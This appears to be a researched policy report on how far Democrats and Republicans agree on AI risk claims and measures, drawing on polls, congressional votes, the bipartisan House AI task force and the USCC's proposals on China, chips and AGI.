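# Which AI risk claims keep support from both US parties, and which divide them

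## How agreement between the parties is measured

US lawmakers have seriously debated artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2020s, and it divides Democrats and Republicans less neatly than immigration or the economy does. Most politicians and voters in both parties agree on some claims about the harm AI can do and on some proposed laws, but they split on others, sometimes sharply.

Three kinds of evidence help distinguish agreement from division: findings of official bodies with equal seats for each party, votes in Congress and the state legislatures, and polls that report Democrats' and Republicans' answers separately. They can conflict. In a June 2026 survey, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that commissions polls and favors AI safety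 rules. Three months later, a single Republican senator stopped a fellow Republican's bill to require such a switch.

This report covers US politics at the federal and state levels. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2021 until January 2023, when Republicans took over the House of Representatives. Republicans won the White House and the Senate in 2024 and kept the House, giving them all three from January 2025. Democrats won back both chambers in November 2026, as Mesa reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026), and take control in January 2027 with President Donald Trump still in office.

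### Evenly divided bodies

An evenly divided body is a commission or task force in which each party, or its appointees, holds half the seats. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), for example, has twelve members, six appointed by each party's leaders in Congress.

With six members from each party, a majority takes seven votes, so neither party can adopt anything alone. The adopted text is decent evidence of agreement, since at least one member of the other party had to accept it. But members who can't win a dispute with their own party's votes can easily avoid it, either by using wording loose enough for everyone to sign, such as "Congress should consider", which creates no obligation, or by leaving the subject out. So a recommendation that gives a named agency a duty is much stronger evidence of agreement than a general statement of concern. Omissions are harder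 to interpret, because the members may have fought over the subject or simply run out of time, and the text doesn't show which.

When party leaders choose people for a group, they can pick those who know the technology or already get along. Twelve such people may agree on something that the 535 members of Congress would not.

### Votes in Congress

A recorded vote is firmer evidence because it shows how each member voted. To get one in the House, a member needs the support of one-fifth of a quorum, according to *House Voting Procedures*, a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

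Many votes leave no such list of names. The House handles most of its business under suspension of the rules, a faster procedure that bars floor amendments, limits debate to 40 minutes and requires two-thirds of those voting. The Congressional Research Service, in *Suspension of the Rules* (2025), counted 681 such measures among the 1,032 that the House took up in 2023 and 2024. Only nine failed, and the House approved 447 by voice vote, in which members call out yes or no and no one records how each member voted.

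Any lopsided House vote on an AI bill has to be read against that base rate. A two-thirds vote is the ordinary way for a measure to get through the House, and the most common subject is government housekeeping, such as the designation of federal facilities. It doesn't take a bill very far, either: the Senate passed 172 of the 545 House bills that first came up this way, or 32%. (Bills that the majority means to pass over the minority's objections usually travel under a "special rule" instead. In those two years not one bill sponsored by the minority party came up under a special rule.)

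A two-thirds vote in the House also doesn't require a majority of each party. If all 435 members vote, the threshold is 290. Democrats will have about 255 seats from January 2027, according to an Associated Press estimate that Mesa cites. If they all vote yes, they need 35 of roughly 180 Republicans, or about one in five. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who cast the same vote or give the same answer. In this example it would be 81 points, though the bill's sponsors could still call it bipartisan.

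Senators can keep a bill from a vote by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending the debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains. Budget measures and nominees need only a simple majority. According to Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, and some of them want to change the rule. Unless they do, most bills will need votes from at least four Republicans, which is again far short of a majority of the party's senators.

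The threat of a filibuster is often enough to block or change a bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority leader may decide not to call the bill up, or its sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid a filibuster. A Senate bill that passes may therefore have been softened in much the same way as a text from an evenly divided body.

Most measures reach the Senate floor by unanimous consent, and the Senate can also pass a bill that way, without debate or a recorded vote. A single objection defeats the request. Senators usually warn their leaders in advance that they will object, which the Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017) describes as placing a "hold". Passage by unanimous consent shows that no senator opposed the bill strongly enough to object, but not that all hundred supported it. A blocked request is even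 weaker evidence of the Senate's views, because it may reflect the objection of only one senator.

The Senate's handling of the AI "kill switch" bill did not show how 98 of its 100 members would have voted. On September 16, 2026, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, which would require a kill switch in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The headline in Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, slightly overstates the result, because an objection blocks only the quickest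 way to advance a bill. The majority leader could still move to take it up, but opponents could filibuster both the motion and the bill, and ending each filibuster can take days of floor time that leaders would rather use for something else.

Two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that two of his other bills passed the same day. One senator can block a bill under this procedure, so these defeats don't establish a split among Republicans in Kennedy's case or between the parties in Warner's.

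Finally, a bill may never come up. In September 2026 several AI bills with sponsors from both parties were waiting in the House, among them a kill-switch bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past Election Day, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Members can force a vote over their leaders' heads with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, and *Discharge Procedure in the House* describes the device as difficult by design and seldom used. So the lack of a vote is good evidence about what the leaders want, and weak evidence about everyone else. (State legislatures have their own rules, and there too it matters who controls the schedule.)

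### The party gap in polls

Polls reach people whom commissions and votes leave out. *Trump and AI* (2026), an AIPI poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15–16, 2026, for example, found both a very small gap between the parties and a very large one. The pollsters asked voters whether they prioritize safety or innovation in AI, and whether they approve of Trump's handling of AI policy.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
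|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize safety | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Prioritize innovation | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 68 points |
| Not sure about it | 10% | 42% | 32 points |

The gap between the parties is 7 points on safety (80% − 73%) and 36 points on approval of Trump (40% − 4%). In the row below, which counts disapproval, the gap on the Trump question is 68 points. The approval and disapproval gaps differ because 42% of Republicans weren't sure. A party gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which answer it refers to, and the unsure share also matters.

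The poll's stated margin of error, 4.0 points, applies to the whole sample, so it doesn't directly show how much of a 7-point gap could be due to chance. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,007, this comes to 3.1 points. The stated margin is higher, presumably because of weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate, and this widens the margin.

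Each party makes up only about a third of the sample, so its margin of error is larger. The Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a sample of 1,067 with a margin of 3 points, in which a subgroup of 160 has a margin of 8. AIPI's September release omits the party sample sizes, but its June survey, also of 1,007 likely voters, had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). Using those numbers in the formula, with the same allowance for weighting, gives a margin of about 7 points for each party. The polling center AP-NORC (2026) reported similar margins in May for a slightly larger sample: 3.8 points for all adults, 5.8 for Democrats and 5.9 for Republicans.

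The gap between the parties has a larger margin of error than either party's figure, because both figures can be off. For two separate groups, the margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. That is roughly 8 points for the safety question and 7 for approval of Trump, where the margin is smaller because margins shrink somewhat as shares move away from one half. So the 7-point gap on safety could easily be zero, but the 36-point gap on approval of Trump could not. These margins are optimistic because they assume random sampling, but AIPI recruited respondents from online panels, and because they leave out errors that come from the questions themselves.

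The way a question is asked can change which party appears more supportive. In June, AIPI told voters that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test their most advanced models before release, and gave them one argument for this and one against. 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were in favor. A few questions later, it asked the same people to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal safety review similar to the one for new drugs, and 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. The 9-point Republican lead became a 12-point Democratic lead, almost entirely because Democrats' answers changed. Perhaps the first wording made Democrats think of the Trump administration, but the survey can't establish whether it did.

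A cross-party claim is a claim or measure that majorities of both parties accept in a body, a vote or a poll. A claim is polarized if the two parties' majorities take opposite sides or the party gap is 20 points or more. The working threshold of 20 points is somewhat arbitrary, but it is at least twice the margin of error on a party gap in a poll of about a thousand people, so chance alone will rarely produce a gap that large.

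A claim can be both cross-party and polarized. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). This claim is cross-party because majorities of both parties agree with it, and polarized because the gap between them is 24 points. The survey's margin of error was 3.5 points for the full sample and larger for each party, so the true Republican figure could be below half.

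In the same survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. The parties differ by 65 points on the same subject when the question names two politicians. Naming them gives respondents what political scientists call an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that shows supporters which position their side holds. This was still the smallest gap among the eight policy areas that Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers tested.

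Polls differ in whom they count as a Democrat or a Republican. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and AP-NORC count independents who lean toward a party as members of it. AIPI's June tables count them separately from party members, and 62% of its independents leaned toward a party. Party gaps from the two kinds of poll are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Four outcomes

A claim about harm and a proposal to do something about it are separate things, and the parties can agree on one without the other. Parties can also disagree with themselves. That leaves four outcomes to look for:

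- Majorities of both parties accept that the harm is real and back the same remedy.
- They accept the harm, but they want different remedies, or one party wants none. The September figures on safety go no further than this, because 80% and 73% have agreed on a priority and on no particular law.
- The parties' majorities take opposite sides, on the harm itself or on the only remedy on offer.
- One party splits internally, as Kennedy and Paul did over the kill switch.

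The gap between the parties can miss splits within them. If 52% of each party says yes, the gap is zero even though nearly half of each party does not. This matters more than usual on AI because Democrats in Congress generally favor heavier rules than Republicans do, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

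The result can also depend on whose agreement is measured. Voters may back a remedy that Congress has never voted on, and most voters may not have heard of a remedy that a commission endorses.

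## The House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, announced a task force to study what Congress should do about AI. Each appointed twelve members from the committees that deal with AI (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). AI legislation had stalled by then, despite a year of proposals and high-level forums (Reuters, *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls*, 2024).

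The two leaders asked how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate", according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). So the members had a firm instruction on innovation and a conditional one on safety. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* notes that they were to produce a report rather than bills. That made agreement easier, because a member could accept a recommendation and still vote against every bill based on it.

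Two Californians ran the task force. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, holds a graduate degree in AI. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, had led the previous year's stalled efforts to regulate the industry and later co-sponsored the House kill-switch bill. Lieu said the group covered a "wide spectrum of political views", but its members may not have disagreed much about AI at the start. In the month the task force launched, one member, Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, was already calling AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties" (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*).

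The members met more than a hundred experts over several months, and some gathered views on their own. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, for instance, asked healthcare organizations for information. On December 17, 2024 the task force released more than 250 pages with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). (Kudrin and colleagues count 85 recommendations.)

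With twelve members each, neither party could have adopted the report alone. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) calls it "consensus-driven", which suggests a stricter but vaguer test than a majority. Consensus leaves no tally of who agreed with which sentence. A member who liked sixty recommendations and disliked five could still go along with the whole report, so all 24 members accepted it as a package, not necessarily each recommendation in it.

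The timing may have mattered too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) notes that the report came out six weeks after the 2024 election, as Republicans prepared to take full control of Congress and the White House. Both sides therefore knew which party would decide what to do with it.

### What the members accepted

The task force chose to leave AI to the agencies that already regulate each industry, and to fill gaps one at a time instead of passing a single general AI law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings and recommendations "closely align" with its own position.

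The wording varies widely within that approach. The table grades ten of the fifteen chapters using the summary by Kudrin and colleagues, so some grades are based on their verbs rather than the task force's. "Asserted" means the members stated the harm as a fact, and "possible" means they said AI can or might cause it.

| Chapter | Harm | Response | New duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own use | Possible: threats to privacy and civil rights | Agencies disclose which AI they use and how they built it | Yes, for agencies |
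| Civil rights | Possible: biased decisions | Agencies protect against discrimination; people stay involved in important decisions | Yes, for agencies |
| Data privacy | Possible: physical, economic and reputational harm | A privacy law for all technologies, contents unspecified | Only if Congress writes the law |
| Content authenticity | Asserted: fake images and recordings | Several tools, among them media literacy and technical fixes | No |
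| National security | Asserted: adversaries are already militarizing AI | Oversight by Congress; training at the Defense Department | No |
| Education and workforce | Played down: AI will add to most jobs, not replace them | Teaching and training | No |
| Energy | Asserted: high emissions, strained power grids | Use of AI to run grids and design power plants better | No |
| Open models | Possible: misuse by criminals and foreign adversaries | No restrictions for now | No |
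| Intellectual property | Asserted: creators can't easily tell whether AI firms use their work | Clarification of existing law while lawsuits continue | No |
| Preemption of state law | None graded | A study | No |

(The other five chapters, on research, small business, agriculture, healthcare and finance, are mostly about helping people to develop and adopt AI.)

The task force did not make its firmest recommendations where it gave its strongest warnings. The members used some of their strongest language on national security, writing that the Chinese Communist Party's lower standards for using AI as a weapon raise "grave concerns". But they recommended that Congress prioritize oversight, which it already has the power to do, and that the Defense Department train its staff.

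The clearest duties in the task force's report fall on the government itself. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, 20 of 23 agencies reported using AI. The task force wanted to require agencies to disclose their data, software, models and uses. If privacy or security prevented an agency from releasing data, it could describe how it had collected the data instead. Both parties had dealt with this issue before. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, noted that Congress had already ordered binding guidance on agencies' use of AI in 2020. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) includes her reaction and fourteen others.

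The agreement on civil rights is more striking, because twelve Republicans accepted that AI can discriminate and that agencies must address it. The members traced the problem to unrepresentative, skewed or incomplete data. They recommended that people stay involved in significant decisions, that regulators get the expertise to handle AI in their own fields, and that people affected by an AI system can find out about it. They also wanted AI producers to develop standards against biased decisions, but none of their recommendations would have prohibited a company from selling a biased system.

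Civil rights groups read the chapter generously. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed it as recognition that AI systems "are harming people right now". Venzke's own paraphrase of the finding was weaker, saying that bias "may arise" from a system's design, its data or its users' mistakes. Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and had advised the task force, thanked Democrats Jeffries and Lieu for making sure that the members considered civil rights. Her thanks hint that the chapter was a Democratic priority that Republicans were willing to accept, but they are weak evidence of how the members negotiated it.

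The members listed several risks of synthetic content, meaning sound, images and video made or altered with software: sexual images of people who had not consented, child sexual abuse material, fraud, copyright infringement, political interference and general mistrust of the media. Elsewhere they referred to the "growing harm" of deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or recordings of people made or altered with AI, and suggested letting people protect rights in their own identity. But they said Congress should weigh free speech and act on demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones.

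The members were less worried about jobs. They expected about 40 percent of US workers to need new skills within three years, but they thought AI would mostly help people do their work. If they are right, training is a sensible remedy, and hardly anyone opposes it. Training does much less for workers whose jobs disappear. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, credited the members with describing worker dislocation but found "few meaningful policy recommendations" in the report.

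Members of both parties accepted that AI's growth brings high carbon emissions and strains power grids. They compared the electricity used to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 to a year's supply for 4,800 homes. They also listed economic benefits, citing an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, for more than 560,000 direct jobs in 2022. A Democrat worried about emissions and a Republican who favors construction could both find support in the chapter.

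### One chapter on state law, three readings

The members got least far on preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. They explained that Congress could impose uniform rules, set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not, or forbid states to act for a certain time. They also granted that states can experiment and fit rules to local needs. Then they recommended a study of existing and possible laws, sector by sector. (House Republicans went on to try a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025.)

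Three of the readers in Iyer and Hendrix's collection interpreted the chapter differently. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors innovation, thought it highlighted the benefits of replacing a patchwork of state laws with one national framework. The ACLU's Venzke took it to mean that Congress should avoid cutting off the states' authority. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the task force "completely punts" on the question, and feared that this would make all its good recommendations irrelevant.

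Thierer seems right about the text. A supporter and an opponent of preemption can both approve of the same chapter, so the members agreed on a list of options, not on a position. The disagreement was easy to see at the time, since Thierer was complaining about a Colorado law and civil rights groups wanted more laws like it.

### What the members left out

An appendix to the task force's report lists antitrust among "Areas for Future Exploration". Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty objected that the market power of a few AI firms was too important to postpone. The members also avoided recommending copyright legislation, citing pending lawsuits. Radsch responded that senators of both parties had already agreed at a hearing that training AI on publishers' work without permission or payment is not fair use, the legal exception that AI companies rely on. If she is right,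 the members may have avoided copyright more out of caution about the courts than because the parties disagreed.

The fifteen chapters also include none about catastrophic risk or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The Kudrin summary, which goes through every chapter, mentions no finding on either. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, took this as a rejection of "AI doom" scenarios. That probably goes too far, since the members accepted that some AI risks are new because the capabilities behind them are new.

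The preference for demonstrable harms works against this subject more than any other, though. Victims of voice-cloning fraud can testify, but people warning of a disaster that has not happened have to rely on tests and forecasts, which a skeptical member can call speculative. Chilson praised the preference because it limits regulation, and Venzke because it protects civil liberties, so it had supporters on both sides who did not object to safety research itself. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, was pleased with the report overall, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, welcomed the support for standards, research and evaluations, which might in time supply the missing evidence.

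The Senate had tried the same exercise on a smaller scale. Its AI working group, made up of Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a policy roadmap on May 15, 2024. Critics complained that it lacked specific calls to action and legislative proposals, and Kudrin and colleagues regard the House report as more developed. But the four senators went further on catastrophic risk. They asked for a better definition of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and for an estimate of how likely and how dangerous it would be. This was only a request for analysis, but it suggests that members of both parties could have agreed to address catastrophic risk in the House report, which was silent on it.

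### The critics and the members' defense

Most of the fifteen reactions mix praise with a complaint that the members had described problems without solving them. Wiley wanted regular testing of AI systems, a ban on biased ones, and specific measures against AI-generated disinformation that undermines the right to vote. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, objected to regulating mostly after the fact. Amina Fazlullah, its head of technology policy advocacy, argued that preventable harms would continue unless Congress required basic guardrails, transparency and safety by design before products reach the public.

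Several civil rights groups supported the AI Civil Rights Act as a remedy. The ACLU listed its sponsors as Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono, both Democrats. The task force had gotten Republicans to acknowledge the harm, but the remedy these groups preferred still had Democratic sponsors. Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also warned that Congress might fund AI generously while Black people and other communities of color bore the burdens of its adoption.

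Free-market critics such as Thierer also complained that the report left things out, but they wanted the opposite additions from critics on the other side. Castro, however, admired the members for not calling for sweeping mandates or untested ideas. A bolder report would presumably have lost the support of members from one party or the other, so it could not have claimed consensus.

The task force's work ended when it delivered the report, and the members' defense of it is largely in the text. They called it "only the first step", and Obernolte and Lieu wrote in their opening letter that they meant it to inform later policymaking. Lieu added, in a statement that Claims Journal quotes, that it provided a foundation for both leadership in innovation and "appropriate guardrails". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected finished bills, but not to the charge that the members postponed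 the questions on which they were most likely to disagree.

### From recommendations to law

Many of the 89 recommendations can't be counted as enacted or not, because goals such as promoting AI literacy or supporting research are matters of degree. The clearest match in federal law is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The task force deserves little credit for the act, since the Senate had passed an earlier version two weeks before the report came out.

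The report's ideas on energy were briefly part of executive policy. On January 14, 2025, President Joe Biden signed an order to speed up building data centers and the clean power to run them. Kudrin and colleagues saw much of the task force's agenda in the order and thought the next administration might keep it because it was about growth. Trump revoked it in July 2025 in another order meant to speed up data centers.

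## National security: China, chips and biological weapons

The members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), also evenly divided between the parties, have gone much further on China than the House task force. In 2024 they unanimously asked Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A year later they proposed, again unanimously, that Chinese customers rent advanced AI chips instead of buying them.

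### How the USCC works

Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor both China and the executive branch, as Mike Kuiken, one of its members, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the Senate's majority and minority leaders each pick three members, according to the USCC's *Fact Sheet*. Each party's leaders therefore pick six of the twelve members, whoever wins an election.

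The USCC's *Charter* requires congressional leaders to choose commissioners with expertise in national security and US-China relations, and requires the commission to report on the security implications of trade with China. People who think the threat from China is exaggerated are therefore unlikely to be chosen. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong notes that the commission is known for hawkish proposals.

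Each member has one vote, a majority of members makes a quorum, and the charter sets no higher threshold for recommendations. All twelve members approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), according to its opening letter, and all twelve approved the *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). In *Opening Statement*, Price (2025) said as chair that building consensus had taken "dedication, discernment, and collegiality", which suggests some bargaining before the vote. As with the House task force, though, the members approved the report as a package.

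| Report | Recommendations | Vote | Main AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 32 | 12–0 | A "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI |
| November 2025 | 28 | 12–0 | Tracking of exported chips; renting instead of selling; stricter refusals of export licenses |
| November 2026 | 30 | Not given on the report's web page | Security reviews of Chinese AI models; proof from chip exporters that US buyers won't go short |

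The commissioners ranked the AGI program first among their ten most important recommendations in 2024. They wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which military orders suppliers must fill first. Their definition of AGI left it unclear when the race would be won, because the same sentence described AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

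The 2025 proposals are narrower and more exact. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress to direct the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to require tracking technology for advanced chips so that it can detect smuggling. Chinese customers could use chips above a certain performance threshold only through the cloud, and cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Cutting off a cloud customer who breaks the rules is easier than recovering a chip already sold. For some exports to China, the bureau would also replace its "presumption of denial", which leaves officials room to approve an export, with a "policy of denial".

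These are duties for a named agency, so they are much firmer evidence of agreement than the task force's chapter on national security. The commissioners did not renew the call for an AGI program in their public recommendations on advanced technology. But one of the 28 recommendations, on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", is classified, so they may not have dropped the idea.

The USCC's next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2026, and covers AI models as well as chips. One chapter is about China's attempt to control the AI technology "stack" from "wafer to weights", meaning the chips, the models and the layers between them. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model works, and many Chinese developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run the model. The commissioners think these open-weight models could endanger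 data and networks. They want independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses such a model in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news story *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

### Dangerous AI, or dangerous China?

Most of these proposals would serve no purpose if China had no AI industry. The 2026 review, for instance, applies to Chinese models, so an American model with the same security flaw could be installed in the same power station without a review. Critics of the 2024 report noticed that its recommendations did not mention AI safety or evaluations of AI models, although the commissioners asked for an investigation of safety certificates for consumer products from China.

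In early 2025, an Axios reporter asked two commissioners how the members had factored in some people's concern that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program to the other commissioners, answered that most people would rather see the US government have the capability than the Chinese government, but added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. Randall Schriver, then vice chair, was more worried about complacency while China pulled ahead than about a lack of regulation. Neither denied the risk, but Kuiken mostly addressed which government should have AGI rather than whether anyone could control it.

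The charter directs the members to study trade with China, which partly explains their silence on loss of control. That silence is therefore weak evidence that the six Republican and six Democratic appointees consider AI safe. Congress has dealt with that danger in separate bills on frontier models. Still, an AGI program would build the technology that the reporter was asking about, and the members could have attached a safety condition to the program without leaving their subject.

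Two Republican committee chairmen in the House, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, came closer to treating a capability as dangerous in itself. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published in full by the House Homeland Security Committee, they warned that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. They compared it to Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had thought it too dangerous for general release five months earlier, and said anyone could strip out the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. That argument would apply to an open-weight model from any country, but the report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

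### Was China racing to AGI?

The case for the 2024 program depended heavily on the idea that China was already in the race. "China is racing towards AGI", commissioner Jacob Helberg told Tong. Critics found almost no evidence of this in the report. In nearly 800 pages, they found AGI mentioned only in the passages recommending the program. They also pointed to factual errors, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. These errors are embarrassing but minor, because someone can get a product's name wrong and still be right about China. The missing evidence is more serious, especially since commissioner Leland Miller told ChinaTalk that the staff often push back when members want to make a claim the evidence doesn't support.

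Later work has made Helberg's claim look weaker. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper published by the USCC itself, distinguishes AGI from what Chinese officials call "general AI", which they want mainly for purposes such as making factories more productive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to put AI to use (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Neither source rules out a secret program or a change of plan.

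Kuiken defended the proposal by telling Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that the country has fallen behind. This is a reasonable argument for preparing but a weaker one for racing, because it would apply equally well if China were doing nothing, and because an American race might persuade Chinese leaders to start racing too. Critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded a buildup to match Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist.

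So the unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties' appointees wanted the United States to reach AGI first, but it adds little to the evidence that China was trying to get there first.

### Congress, the White House and chip exports

The two parties in Congress have mostly agreed with each other about chips and disagreed with the White House. The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion rule, which also limited sales to most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule.

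It did so in a press release. The Government Accountability Office later decided that the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, in a decision reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The decision matters because the act lets Congress overturn a rule with a resolution that senators can't filibuster, though the president can still veto the resolution.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs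 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records of these approvals.

Members of Congress had already tried to limit such sales. In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, which passed 77–20 in October. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December, though they kept limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

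The House took up several more bills in 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress in the House |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud | Passed 369–22 in January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licenses for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and let Congress review them | Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2, with one member voting present, in January 2026 |
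| Chip Security Act | Require ways to check where exported chips are | Approved in committee |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same | Approved in committee |

The first row is the best evidence of agreement because it records a vote by the whole House. Of the 391 members who voted, 22 opposed the bill. Even if all 22 had come from the same party, the gap between the parties would have been about 12 points, too small to count as polarized.

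Committee votes also show support from both parties. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* would amend the main export control law, and members of Congress modeled its review on the one that already lets them block arms sales. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter in favor of tighter controls, describes the majorities for the last three bills as "overwhelming" and bipartisan. In April the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of export bills with support from both parties, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that the objections would come from industry and the White House.

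At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, members of both parties also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI over China, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, testified that smuggling and loopholes might be undermining "years of bipartisan policy".

Republicans' votes are more informative here than Democrats' because Republicans who oppose Trump's chip sales contradict their own party's president, while Democrats who oppose them risk nothing within their party. Dozens of Republicans opposed the sales in committee, and far more voted for the cloud bill on the floor.

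Miller told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department has a standing reason to go easy on export controls, because the secretary has to promote American business abroad while a lower-ranking official in the department runs the controls. That explanation has little to do with Trump, so if Miller is right, a Democratic president could also come into conflict with Congress over chips. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, noted that senior officials under Biden had also disagreed about how aggressively to use such controls.

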